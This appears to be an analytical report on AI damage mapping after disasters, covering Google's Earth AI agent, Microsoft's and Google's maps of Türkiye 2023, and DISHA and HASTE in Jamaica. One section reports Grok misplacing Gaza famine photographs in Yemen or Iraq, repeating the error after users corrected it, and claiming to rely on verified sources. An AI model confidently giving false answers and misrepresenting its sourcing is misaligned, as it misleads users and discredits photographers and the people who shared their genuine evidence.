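One published query is closer to humanitarian work. The task is to estimate structural damage from the 2022 floods in Sindh and Balochistan, using radar images, and to rank places for reconstruction grants. Slonim and colleagues explain how experts would do it.

The experts would first align the radar images from before and after the flood and limit the analysis to existing towns. Smooth water reflects the radar signal away from the satellite, so a sharp drop in the echo suggests standing water. An echo that stays strong but differs from the earlier pass may indicate rubble. They would then combine the density of destroyed buildings with poverty and population figures for each union council, a local administrative area.

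Slonim and colleagues warn that radar alone may not establish structural damage, and that the analysis might also need angled or ground-level photographs. A grants officer who saw only a ranking of areas could not detect errors in the damage counts behind it. Suppose area A has 400 collapsed houses and a poverty rate of 30%, and area B has 250 and 60%. Multiplying the two figures ranks B first, by 150 to 120. If the radar analysis wrongly counted another 150 flooded but intact houses in A as collapsed, A would score 165 and move ahead.

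### Evidence from outside Google

All these scores come from Google. Bell and colleagues list validations by universities and companies, but these tested the population model, for example in forecasting dengue in Brazil, and not how well Earth AI reads images.

The same paper also reports damage predictions made without images of the damage, though they are easy to mistake for image-based mapping. They came from a model by the Google X project Bellwether, which used wind forecasts and data about buildings and population. Three days before Hurricane Ian, the model would have predicted 2,575 damaged buildings in a sample where 2,496 were later damaged. The total was only 3% off, but the model was much less accurate about individual buildings. In a test on held-out hurricanes, using the storms' observed tracks, its recall was 60% and its precision 57%.

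Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, name the UN, NGOs and emergency responders among the partners in Google's crisis work. That is evidence of cooperation, but not of how well the agent performs for them. No evaluation found so far comes from a humanitarian organization that used the agent in a response. Slonim and colleagues write that queries from real organizations would give the most direct measure of its usefulness, but leave that test to future work.

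### Grok and the photograph from Gaza City

On 2 August 2025, AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa took a picture of a severely malnourished girl in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When X users asked Grok where the picture came from, it answered that it showed a Yemeni child in 2018, according to The Sun Malaysia's *AI chatbot Grok misidentifies Gaza famine photo as Yemen*. Samaa TV reports that Grok named the child as Amal Hussain, who died that year, and repeated the claim after users corrected it. Grok told users who challenged it that it relied on verified sources.

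AFP knew the origin because its own photographer had taken the picture. The coverage includes facts that nobody could have recovered from the image alone. The caption in Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok under fire for Gaza child image error* (2025) identifies the girl as nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas and gives her mother's name, the place and the date. Her mother told AFP that Mariam's weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to nine.

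The wrong answer spread widely. According to the Bangkok Post's *Grok image checks mislocate photos* (2025), it led people to accuse Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation, although the photograph was genuine evidence of hunger.

Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethicist, told AFP that a chatbot might place such a photograph in almost any country with a famine (Al-Monitor, 2025). He also thinks Grok is biased towards the politics of Elon Musk, whose company built it. But Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen, according to The Sun Malaysia, so political bias need not be the cause of the error. Both models may have wrongly matched the picture to older press photographs of hungry children in Yemen. If so, a user who asked both chatbots would have taken the second wrong answer as confirmation of the first.

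Grok also misplaced other photographs from Gaza that summer.

| Photograph | Grok's answer | Actual origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mariam Dawwas, by Omar al-Qattaa (AFP) | Yemen, 2018 | Gaza City, 2 August 2025 |
| Another starving child, by al-Qattaa (AFP) | Yemen, 2016 | Gaza, July 2025 |
| Malnourished child, by Jehad Alshrafi (AP) | Yemen, 2016 | Gaza, July 2025 |
| Girl begging for food, by Abdel Kareem Hana (AP) | Near Mount Sinjar, Iraq, 10 August 2014 | Gaza City, 26 July 2025 |

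Digital Journal reports that the error about al-Qattaa's July photograph led users to accuse the French newspaper Libération. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, traced the false claim about Alshrafi's pictures to Grok's replies under a US senator's post and confirmed the pictures' origin through the named photographer.

Grok's answer about the begging girl was the most detailed. According to DW, it said she was a Yazidi fleeing the Islamic State group and added that the picture was "not from Gaza in 2025, despite recent misattributions". The exact date and place made the reply sound researched, and EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* reports that many users repeated it.

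These cases are known because journalists investigated them, so they can't be used to estimate how often Grok gets a photograph's location wrong. A wrong reply such as "this is Yemen, 2018" becomes part of the text around the image, and that text can then mislead other VLMs, as posts sometimes did in the test by Hughes and Bao.

### Generated and recycled images

Grok has also made the opposite error, accepting a fake image as real. On 24 July 2025, X users shared AI-generated pictures of Egyptians throwing bottles of food into the sea for people in Gaza. Two carried Grok's watermark. When a user asked whether the images were AI-generated, Grok answered no and described them as showing a real event that day, according to Poynter (2025).

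The broadcaster AJ+ had published a video that day of a man throwing such bottles. Someone who checked only whether people were throwing them would have found support for the story and might have accepted the images too.

Recycled images are real photographs presented as evidence of a different event. In August 2025 the Turkish broadcaster TRT World illustrated a story about hunger in Gaza with a picture of a Yemeni child taken almost ten years earlier, according to The Jewish Chronicle. The newspaper does not attribute the broadcaster's mistake to a VLM.

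"Yemen, years ago" would have been the right answer for this picture. A chatbot that gave that answer for every photograph of a starving child would catch TRT World's mistake but wrongly discredit al-Qattaa's work. A fair test therefore has to include genuine new photographs as well as false ones.

It should also score generated and recycled images separately, because they call for different evidence. A recycled photograph may have no visual flaws. A copy dated before the supposed event proves that someone reused it, but failing to find one proves little. A generated image has no photographer to contact and no original camera files. A watermark can help identify it, but someone can crop the watermark out.

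No test found so far measures how well VLMs detect AI-generated or recycled disaster images. The high scores that Al-Mohannadi and colleagues report are for interpreting what photographs show, not for tracing their origin.

Even a fairly good detector could do harm. Suppose an organization receives 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are generated or recycled. A VLM rejects 40 of these but also rejects 10% of the genuine ones. Of the 135 photographs it rejected, 95 would be genuine.

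### What the user can check

The table compares what the published descriptions and quoted replies offer a user.

| | PromptAid Vision | Google's agent | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked location | None described | Points and areas on a map | Only a place name in the text |
| Source | The image the user uploaded | Named datasets and a list of steps | None in the Sinjar reply that DW quotes |
| Confidence level | None described, though experts can score the answer afterwards | No numerical level described, but the agent has instructions to report uncertainty in best-effort mode | None in the quoted reply, which states its claim as fact |
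| Most direct check | Compare the text with the image | Open the data and the marked areas | Find the photographer and the original caption |

A marked location is the most useful of these for a claim about damage. If the agent reported only that 40% of Lahaina's tiles showed damage, a user would have nothing to inspect. If it also outlined the flagged tiles on a map, an analyst could open 20 of them and count how many contained damaged buildings, then check 20 unflagged tiles for missed damage. Bell and colleagues describe a map display for the agent but did not include it in their formal tests.

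A confidence level would also help if it matched the model's accuracy, so that about 80% of answers marked 80% certain were correct. A model's tone is not a reliable guide to accuracy, since Grok sounded sure about Sinjar even though it was wrong.

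## Türkiye 2023: damage maps checked against health facilities

On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes above magnitude 7 struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria, killing more than 55,000 people. Microsoft and Google each mapped the damage from satellite images, using a model built for that task. Researchers outside both companies later compared the maps with other damage records, some collected on the ground. Few operational AI damage maps have undergone such a comparison.

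### From pixels to damaged buildings

Microsoft made its map for AFAD, Türkiye's disaster agency, from images taken in the first three days. Robinson, Gupta and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Turkey Earthquake Report* that 3,849 buildings in four cities were damaged or destroyed. Planet (2023), a satellite company that supplied some of the images, estimated that more than 160,000 people lived in or right beside those buildings.

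After the model had been trained on xBD, Microsoft's team labelled parts of the new images as background, undamaged building or damaged building, and trained the model further on those labels. This second step adapts the model to the look of one disaster, including the local buildings and the angle and sharpness of the images. It needs little labelling. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) reports that 153 labelled examples were enough when the team mapped tornado damage in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, a month later. The whole process took under two hours per satellite scene.

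The trained model put every pixel into one of the three classes. Software then laid building footprints over the result and calculated a figure for each building:

damage fraction = pixels in the footprint predicted as damaged ÷ valid pixels in the footprint

A house of 10 by 12 metres covers 480 pixels if each pixel is half a metre wide. If the model marks 216 of them as damaged, the damage fraction is 45%. The fraction includes only what looks damaged from above, so a house with a cracked frame and a sound roof can score zero.

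In the Rolling Fork test, a single damaged pixel was enough to count a building as damaged. The health-facility study in Türkiye set the cut-off at 40% of a building's pixels. The house above, where the model marked 216 pixels, would count as damaged under that rule, but with 180 marked pixels it would not.

### The health-facility study

After an earthquake, medical teams need to know which hospitals and pharmacies are still standing. Researchers from Stanford University and the medical aid organization Direct Relief tested whether the two maps could show this (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025, *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*). They looked up 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies in Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun.

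Google's model scored a point at the centre of each building instead of an outline, and its developers had set a separate cut-off for each city. On Microsoft's map, the points marking some facilities fell just outside any building. The researchers therefore counted a facility as damaged if the centre of a damaged building lay within 25 metres. This rule could also flag an intact pharmacy beside a collapsed house.

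Little field data was available to check the damage maps. The Turkish Nephrological Institute supplied damage records for the dialysis centres, and two people judged damage to the hospitals from satellite images. The pharmacies, 92% of the sample, had no reference data, so recall and specificity were calculated from only 38 facilities. The counts in the table are derived from the percentages that Ramachandran and colleagues report.

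| | Damaged | Found by Microsoft | Found by Google | Undamaged | Wrongly flagged by Microsoft | Wrongly flagged by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals (judged from images) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Dialysis centres (field truth) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 3 | 31 | 2 | 1 |

Each map found three of the seven damaged facilities, a recall of 43%. Specificity was 94% for Microsoft's map and 97% for Google's. With so few damaged facilities, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 10% to 82%, so the study shows that the maps missed damage, but not precisely how much.

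The separate results for hospitals and dialysis centres matter more than the total. Microsoft's map found every damaged hospital, but the people who decided which hospitals were damaged also used overhead imagery, so damage they could not see from above would not have counted as a miss. The map found none of the four dialysis centres that field data showed were damaged. Ramachandran and colleagues think hospitals were easier because they are larger and stand apart from other buildings. They may be right, but the different ways of identifying damage could produce the same pattern. Four centres is also a very small sample, and a map with a true recall as high as 60% could plausibly miss them all.

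The comparison between the two maps is firmer because it used all 492 facilities. Microsoft's map flagged 51 and Google's 21, and Cohen's kappa was 0.32, which the researchers call fair agreement. The maps agreed on about 91% of facilities, mostly because both showed most of them as undamaged. The reported figures imply that only about 13 facilities were on both lists, out of 59 on at least one, so an agency using Google's list instead of Microsoft's would have sent its teams to largely different places.

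Agreement also varied between cities, from a kappa of 0.36 in Antakya to 0.05 in İskenderun. Antakya had the most damage, which may have made damaged buildings easier for both models to detect. Differences in building density could also explain some of the variation.

### What the rates mean for a medical team

Suppose a region has 1,000 health facilities, of which 100 are damaged. At its error rates, Microsoft's map would flag 43 of those 100, miss the other 57, and wrongly flag 54 undamaged facilities. A team that visited all 97 flagged facilities would find damage at fewer than half of them.

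The unflagged facilities are the greater worry. Of these 903 facilities, 57 are damaged, or about one in 16, compared with one in ten among all facilities. An unflagged facility is therefore somewhat less likely to be damaged, but a coordinator who sent patients to unflagged facilities without phoning first would sometimes send them to damaged ones.

Ramachandran and colleagues also tried judging facilities by their surroundings. They divided the cities into cells of 0.125 square kilometres, roughly 350 metres across, and calculated the share of damaged buildings in each. They counted any facility in the worst-hit quarter of cells as likely damaged. On Microsoft's map, this raised recall from three of seven to five of seven, or 71%, and lowered specificity to 87%. Since only three hospitals were damaged, at least two of the five were dialysis centres that the building-by-building method had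 missed. On Google's map, recall rose less, to four of seven, with a specificity of 84%.

The table applies the Microsoft rates to the same 1,000 facilities.

| | Building by building | By area |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged facilities found | 43 | 71 |
| Damaged facilities missed | 57 | 29 |
| Undamaged facilities flagged | 54 | 117 |
| Precision | 44% | 38% |
| Damaged share of unflagged facilities | 6.3% | 3.6% |

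Judging by area finds 28 more damaged facilities but requires 91 more visits. That seems worthwhile if a visit takes an hour, but not if each one needs a helicopter. The method also shows only that a facility stands in a badly hit area. Because it flags a quarter of the cells by design, it would produce a list of "likely damaged" facilities even after a mild earthquake. Ramachandran and colleagues suggest using it to find neighbourhoods with both heavy damage and many health facilities, where temporary clinics may be needed. Direct Relief's *After Disaster, AI Models Support Rapid Understanding of Health Facility Damage* (2025) says many questions remain before response agencies can fully trust such models.

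### Why damaged buildings were missed

Two of the researchers compared both maps with satellite images for 50 facilities: all the hospitals and dialysis centres and 12 pharmacies. They judged the damage reading wrong for 11. Six of these appeared to have collapsed completely, with plenty of rubble visible, but at least one of the models had not classified them as damaged.

A damage model can miss the worst damage partly because the footprint calculation ignores rubble outside a building's outline. When a block of flats topples sideways, much of its rubble lands in the street and goes uncounted. In their later report on HASTE, Robinson and colleagues call this a known limitation of the Türkiye map and say it made the map prone to miss damaged buildings. A flattened building may also no longer look like a building, so the model classes part of the rubble as background.

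HASTE calculates the damage fraction for the building outline alone and with margins of 10 and 20 metres around it, which would catch some of the rubble. But a 10-metre margin makes the area counted for a house 10 metres square about eight times as large. In a dense street, most of that area belongs to the neighbours, so a 40% cut-off no longer means the same thing.

Faulty outlines were a more common problem than misread damage. For 13 of the 50 facilities, Microsoft's map had merged several small buildings into one outline. If three equal houses share an outline and one collapses, the damage fraction is 33%, so all three count as undamaged if the cut-off is 40%. The merging was widespread, with an average cell containing 36 buildings in Microsoft's data and 98 in Google's. Google's map tended to make the opposite error, placing several points on one large building, so damage to a single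 wing could get a whole hospital marked as damaged.

Better outlines would not help where the damage is invisible from above. *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) shows a building in Antakya that engineers on site graded as very heavily damaged. Microsoft's map gave it a damage fraction of 0% because the damage was on its sides. Maps made from overhead images also miss interior damage under an intact roof.

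Voelker and colleagues also compared Microsoft's map with building inspections by the Turkish environment ministry and found a correlation of 0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation with the Copernicus experts' maps was 0.62, so the model agreed much better with experts viewing the damage from above than with inspectors on the ground. Even a perfect model would have fallen short of 1 against the inspections, because the ministry's data were preliminary, dating from two weeks after the earthquakes, and the share of a roof that is damaged is a different measure from an engineer's grade.

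The same approach did much better in Rolling Fork. The American Red Cross assessed the town's buildings on the ground, and Robinson and colleagues matched 830 of these records to the map. For buildings with major damage or worse, precision was 86% and recall was 80%. Tornadoes tear off roofs, which is visible from above, and a small town in Mississippi has fewer merged outlines than central Antakya. The lower cut-off must have helped recall too. Ramachandran and colleagues describe their 40% cut-off as a best estimate that needs testing, so part of the 43% recall in Türkiye may be due to the cut-off rather than the model.

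### Drone and satellite labels for the same buildings

If satellite images hide damage, people who label them will undercount it, and a model trained on their labels will too. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much human labels depend on the type of image, using 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after three US hurricanes, Ian, Michael and Harvey. About 90% of the buildings were photographed after Ian.

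The drone labels came from an existing dataset. For the satellite images, 83 people labelled the same buildings using the same footprints and xBD damage scale. Reviewers then checked every label and changed about a quarter of them. Neither the labellers nor the reviewers saw the drone images. Each satellite image was taken between five days before and two days after the drone flight. The researchers left out one site where the flood water had changed between the two.

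The drone and satellite labels differed for 32% of the buildings when the researchers used the satellite image closest in date to the drone flight. Many buildings appeared in several satellite images, so the figure depended on which image was used. It fell to 29% when the researchers chose an image that agreed with the drone label wherever possible, and rose to 36% when they chose one that disagreed wherever possible.

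Where the drone and satellite labels disagreed, the satellite labels usually showed less damage. Among buildings with "major damage" in the drone labels, about 2.4 had "minor damage" or "no damage" in the satellite labels for every one that kept its grade. The number of destroyed buildings was similar in both sets of labels. Emergency mappers have likewise found lighter damage grades unreliable at satellite resolution.

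Only 7.4% of pairs of satellite images of the same building received different labels. The reviewers looked at all the satellite images of a building together, which probably lowered this figure. Even so, a quality check based on a second reading of satellite imagery can confirm a label that drone imagery would contradict.

Manzini and colleagues had no field data to check against, so they cannot say which source was right, and their results may not apply to earthquakes. Drone images are sharper, but people misread them too. The paper cites a US National Academies review of Lake Charles, Louisiana, where officials used drone images in place of inspections after Hurricane Laura. Errors in the labels led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired.

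### How well people did

A recall of 43% is less poor than it sounds, because people who read satellite images also miss a great deal. In Türkiye, Voelker and colleagues found that 50.3% of the buildings the ministry recorded as collapsed had not been graded "destroyed" by the Copernicus experts. The Copernicus maps may have shown some of these as "damaged", in which case a team looking for any damage would have missed fewer. Overall accuracy was still 96.1%, because collapsed buildings were a small minority.

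The most detailed check of volunteers' damage tags followed Typhoon Haiyan, which hit the Philippines in November 2013. According to the American Red Cross's *Typhoon Haiyan (Yolanda) Interim Report*, more than 1,700 volunteers contributed to OpenStreetMap during the response, and some of them tagged buildings as damaged or destroyed from satellite images, without AI. The Red Cross and REACH, a humanitarian data initiative, then sent local students to inspect 1,340 buildings in six municipalities. The students' maps showed the buildings but not the volunteers' tags, so the tags could not influence the students.

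*Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (IMPACT Initiatives, 2014) reports that only 36% of the tags were right. The table shows what the students found.

| Volunteers' tag | Share of buildings | Condition on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 38% | 50% had major damage or were destroyed |
| Damaged | 29% | 8% destroyed, 71% partial or major damage, 21% undamaged |
| Destroyed | 33% | 16% destroyed, 43% major damage, 25% partial damage, 15% undamaged |

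Across the whole survey, 53% of buildings had major damage or were destroyed. Among buildings tagged as undamaged, the figure was 50%, so an aid worker could learn almost nothing from the tag. The interim report still said volunteers had done a reasonably good job of identifying affected buildings, but it concluded overall that the data were not reliable enough for damage analysis or recovery planning.

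Some of the mismatch may come from the survey's timing. The students started 20 days after the typhoon, but the volunteers had used images taken 7 to 10 days after it, so people had time to make repairs. Repairs could explain why a building tagged as destroyed was standing, but not why half of those tagged as undamaged were in ruins or badly damaged. IMPACT Initiatives rechecked the satellite images for a sample of these "undamaged" buildings and found that the volunteers had mostly tagged what they could see, and had made a mistake in about 20% of cases. The images had pixels about a metre across, coarser than those used in Türkiye.

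Volunteers exaggerated the damage most in Tacloban, the city that dominated the news. IMPACT Initiatives suggests a "media effect", in which people who expect devastation see it in unclear images. In Carles, which volunteers mapped only when the researchers asked, they never overestimated the damage, though only 39% of their tags were right. But they had also mapped Carles carefully from pre-disaster images first, which could explain the difference equally well.

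The 36% also leaves out buildings that were missing from the map. The American Red Cross counted 374 such structures, 19.8% of those its survey covered. Some had been reduced to scattered debris, and others were poorer families' makeshift shelters, often too small to see in a satellite image even before the storm.

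## Jamaica 2025: two AI systems map damage after Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck south-western Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. UNOSAT mapped the damage with DISHA, which runs Google's damage models, and Microsoft mapped it with HASTE. Both are dedicated damage models. Both teams checked their maps against damage that people had identified in images. DISHA's published check compares damage density across areas, while Microsoft's compares individual buildings.

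### How DISHA scores buildings

UN Global Pulse reports that the DISHA team processed dozens of satellite images after Melissa. They covered 3,776 square kilometres, about a third of the island, and the system gave preliminary damage scores to over 385,000 buildings. A DISHA assessment runs like this:

1. An analyst uploads images from before and after the disaster and marks the area to assess.
2. Google's Open Buildings model finds the buildings and draws their footprints.
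3. A pretrained damage model makes a first assessment, with no local training.
4. If local labels seem worthwhile, analysts grade a sample of buildings by comparing the two images, and DISHA fine-tunes a model called SKAI on their grades.
5. The fine-tuned model classifies the remaining buildings, and analysts correct the result before UNOSAT publishes it.

The optional fourth step can take a lot of work. Bromley, Jauer and Matias report in *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response* that the best models needed at least 500 examples of each class. If 5% of buildings are damaged, analysts would have to label about 10,000 random buildings to find 500 damaged ones. DISHA therefore uses its first assessment to pick a sample with a higher share of damaged buildings, but some disasters damage fewer than 500 buildings in the area of interest.

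In tests on nine earlier disasters, DISHA let the team cover seven times as much area and cut the time for a first assessment to less than a day, one-sixth of what it had been. UN Global Pulse does not say whether analysts added local labels for Melissa.

A separate study suggests that such labels would have helped. *Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards* (2026) tested a dedicated roof-damage model, trained on images of Joplin, Missouri, on aerial images of Jamaica after Melissa. Jamaican houses often had tiled roofs next to paved terraces, so both the roofs and their surroundings looked different from those in Joplin. The model improved after fine-tuning on Jamaican images, but on some of them it was still less accurate than in Joplin, largely because the damaged patches were small.

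### Whether SKAI uses a vision-language model

No published evidence shows that DISHA uses a VLM in operation. SKAI Zero-Shot made the first assessment in an earlier version, and Bromley and colleagues describe it as a "pre-trained vision model". It produces a heat map of likely damage from the post-disaster image. SKAI's public code page describes a machine-learning tool for assessing buildings and does not mention a VLM.

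The doubt arises because Google has since given DISHA newer models, which UN Global Pulse describes as fine-tuned versions of Remote Sensing Foundations. Bell and colleagues explain that this family includes an image encoder meant for fine-tuning, the Earth AI agent's object detector, and the phrase-matching model that Google calls a VLM.

UN Global Pulse does not say which of these the damage model comes from. The encoder seems most likely, because Google built it to be adapted to specific tasks. Even the phrase-matching model would not be a VLM as this report uses the term.

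Some research on SKAI does use language. *Robust Disaster Assessment from Aerial Imagery Using Text-to-Image Synthetic Data* (2024) used prompts such as "a bird's-eye view of a building destroyed by a hurricane" to generate artificial training images, although the image generator is not a VLM either.

### How HASTE learns from one scene

HASTE offers two methods, and in Jamaica Microsoft used the one based on segmentation. As in Türkiye, an analyst labels parts of the post-disaster image. For Melissa, the model also had a class for cloud.

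HASTE then trains a new model on that scene alone. The model starts with general visual features learned from ordinary photographs, with no earlier training on xBD, unlike the model for Türkiye. Because it only has to work on this scene, it avoids the loss of accuracy that usually comes with moving a model to a new disaster. One round of labelling, training and checking takes one to two hours. Finally, HASTE joins the pixel predictions to building footprints.

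The analyst can reduce false alarms by drawing a rough outline around a district that is clearly undamaged. Training then tries to minimise

loss = average error on the labelled pixels + average predicted probability of damage in the undamaged district

If the model gives pixels in that district an average damage probability of 20%, the second term adds 0.2 to the loss. Training pushes this term towards zero, so one rough outline can replace many careful labels.

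The other method skips this training. A pretrained image model turns each building into a list of numbers, called features, that describe how it looks. The analyst clicks on a few buildings and labels them, and a small classifier in the web browser calculates

probability of damage = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Here *x* is the building's features, and *w* and *b* are the weights the classifier learns from the labels. The classifier can start with three labelled buildings and rescores the scene within seconds of each new label. But it scores only buildings that have footprints, while the segmentation method also maps damage between them.

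Robinson and colleagues tested the feature method on xBD, using only the post-disaster images. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen damaged building gets a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Source of the features | Trained on 1% of labels | Trained on 50% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| MOSAIKS, the default in HASTE | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2 (small), another option in HASTE | 0.82 | 0.92 |
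| DINOv3 (large), in the experiment only | 0.84 | 0.92 |

For comparison, an ordinary image network scored 0.77 when trained on 1% of the labels and 0.88 when trained on all of them. MOSAIKS runs quickly and takes little compute, but it needed half the labels to match DINOv3's score with 1%. An analyst short of time would probably do better to switch from the default to DINOv3. Robinson and colleagues did not run the same experiment on the segmentation method, so the evidence for the Jamaica maps comes from checks made in Jamaica.

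### What DISHA's similarity score measures

UN Global Pulse reports similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.94 between DISHA's maps of Jamaica and maps that analysts made by eye. In St. Elizabeth, one of the worst-hit parishes, the score was 0.91 against maps by UNOSAT and Copernicus analysts. UN Global Pulse calls the score r² and treats anything above 0.8 as good enough for operational use.

It says that the score comes from correlating two maps of damage density, but gives neither a formula nor the size of the areas compared. The description fits a squared correlation. To calculate one, a researcher would divide the parish into areas and count the damaged buildings in each area on both maps. If *x* is the analysts' count, *y* is DISHA's count, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all areas, then

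r² = [Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ)]² ÷ [Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

This measures how closely the two sets of counts follow a straight line. Halving all of DISHA's counts would leave it unchanged. The table shows three invented maps of four areas where half the buildings are damaged. Map A shows exactly half of the damaged buildings in each area. Map B marks buildings as damaged by coin toss, and the table gives its average result. Map C shows all the damage in three areas but only half in the worst-hit one.

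| | Buildings | Damaged | Flagged by map A | Flagged by map B | Flagged by map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Area 2 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Area 3 | 600 | 300 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Area 4 | 800 | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Recall | | | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Precision | | | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| r² | | | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

Map A has a perfect r² although it misses 500 damaged buildings. Map B, which labels buildings by coin toss, also has a perfect r², because areas with more buildings have both more damage and more coin tosses. Map C has the worst r², although its recall is by far the best.

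A high r² is still useful for some decisions. Map A ranks the four areas correctly, so an agency could use it to decide where to send its first teams, whereas map C makes the worst-hit area look no worse than area 2. But a team that needs to find particular houses or know how many tents to bring can't rely on r².

Some researchers use the same symbol for the coefficient of determination, which does penalise wrong counts. Map A would score −0.5 on that measure. DISHA's scores would mean much more if the team had used it, but UN Global Pulse's wording suggests they used the squared correlation.

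The size of the areas matters too, because errors on single buildings tend to cancel out in larger areas. PreventionWeb's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE)*, a separate remote estimate of Melissa's damage, reported high confidence for overall damage but low confidence for individual assets, so it gave results only by parish and broad type of asset.

DISHA's comparison also took into account that SKAI mainly detects severe damage and destruction. If the team did this by removing lighter damage from the analysts' maps, the score would not measure how well SKAI detects lightly damaged homes.

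UN Global Pulse gives no recall or precision for individual buildings in Jamaica. In the earlier tests, Bromley and colleagues found that SKAI reached an accuracy of 0.75 or more when it had a large, balanced set of labels. According to SKAI's code page, it matched experts on 85–98% of buildings in many past disasters. Neither figure measures how much of the damage SKAI found.

### From the damage map to a debris estimate

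The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used the damage maps to estimate how much debris Melissa had left and where. Nine days after landfall, UNDP's *More than 4.8 million tonnes of debris left by Hurricane Melissa* (2025) put the total for western Jamaica at more than 4.8 million tonnes, or about 480,000 truckloads. This consisted of 2.1 million tonnes from buildings, 1.4 million tonnes of personal property and 1.3 million tonnes of vegetation. UN Global Pulse says the analysis would have taken weeks without the maps, and that the prime minister referred to it in a briefing to parliament.

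UNDP credits the damage data to UNOSAT and Copernicus but does not separate the AI results from the analysts' maps, so DISHA's share of the estimate is unknown. UNDP called its figures minimum estimates and expected them to rise.

A debris estimate depends on the number of damaged buildings, and r² doesn't measure the accuracy of that number. If the maps had shown only half the damaged buildings, and building debris rises in proportion to their number, the true amount of building debris would be 4.2 million tonnes, double the estimate. Clearing it would take another 210,000 truckloads. The ranking of areas could still be right, so crews might start in the right places but with far too few trucks.

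### HASTE's building-by-building checks

Microsoft issued its first public damage data on 31 October, three days after landfall, according to Microsoft AI for Good Lab's *Hurricane Melissa* (2025). HASTE mapped four areas totalling about 2,300 square kilometres. Microsoft used commercial satellite images of Black River and Montego Bay, and aerial images of the parishes of St. Elizabeth and Westmoreland that the US agency NOAA collected in the days after the storm.

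To check a HASTE map, an analyst labels a sample of buildings by eye, and the software compares these labels with the model's. Robinson and colleagues report the results below.

| Area | Recall | Precision | Estimated damaged buildings | 95% confidence interval | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black River | 96% | 82% | 31,000 | 26,000–37,000 | 62% |
| Montego Bay | 86% | 71% | 18,000 | 15,000–20,000 | 49% |
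| St. Elizabeth | 76% | 91% | 20,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Westmoreland | Not given | Not given | 21,000 | Not given | Not given |

This is more informative than an r² because it shows both kinds of error. In Montego Bay, the analyst saw no damage on 29% of the buildings the model flagged. Direct Relief's *Using Technology to Measure Power Outages, Critical Infrastructure Damage After Hurricane Melissa* (2025) used Microsoft's early results to look for damaged hospitals and clinics there. Given this rate of false alarms, it would have been worth phoning each flagged clinic before diverting patients or supplies.

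The figures also look good partly because damage was common. If 62% of the buildings in Black River were damaged, a map that flagged every building would have had 100% recall and 62% precision. Assuming the samples had the same share of damage as the estimates, HASTE wrongly flagged about a third of the undamaged buildings in both Black River and Montego Bay. Precision would fall to about 24% at Black River's error rates in a district where 10% of buildings were damaged.

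For every 100 damaged buildings, HASTE flagged about 117 in Black River and 121 in Montego Bay, but only 84 in St. Elizabeth. Robinson and colleagues say that HASTE's maps tend to miss damage, which was true of Türkiye but fits only one of the three areas checked in Jamaica. An agency therefore can't correct the raw count with one fixed factor and has to check a sample in each new scene.

Recall was lowest in St. Elizabeth, even though it had aerial images. This may be because analysts can see lighter damage in sharper images, so there is more damage for the model to miss. If so, its recall there isn't directly comparable with its recall on the satellite scenes.

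### What the totals leave out

Cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building footprints in the Black River scene and 17,000 of the 61,000 in Montego Bay. HASTE marks these buildings as unknown. If someone filtered the map to show only damaged buildings, the unknown ones would disappear and a village under cloud would look undamaged.

The estimate of 31,000 damaged buildings in Black River covers only buildings larger than 50 square metres. If 31,000 is 62% of them, there are about 50,000 such buildings. But only 45,000 buildings of any size were free of cloud, so the estimate apparently includes some that were hidden. If so, it depends on damage having been as common under the cloud as outside it, and the confidence interval probably doesn't account for the possibility that it wasn't.

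Robinson and colleagues do not give the number of buildings in each sample. Black River's interval is roughly as wide as a simple random sample of 75 buildings would produce. The 96% recall would then mean that the model missed two of about 46 damaged buildings, and the true recall could be as low as 85%.

The size limit matters for poorer families. A house of 50 square metres is about seven metres on each side, so the totals exclude many small homes and shelters, which may be among the buildings a hurricane destroys most easily.

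The four estimates also shouldn't be added to give a total of 90,000 damaged buildings, because the town of Black River is in St. Elizabeth and the satellite and aerial maps may count some of the same buildings. The name "Black River" also refers to different areas in different assessments. UNOSAT's *Building Damage Assessment in Black River Village, Saint Elizabeth Parish* (2025) counted 314 destroyed and 1,183 damaged buildings in an image from the day after landfall. This is about a twentieth of HASTE's figure, but UNOSAT mapped only the settlement, while HASTE's scene had 110,000 building footprints.

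### What field surveys found

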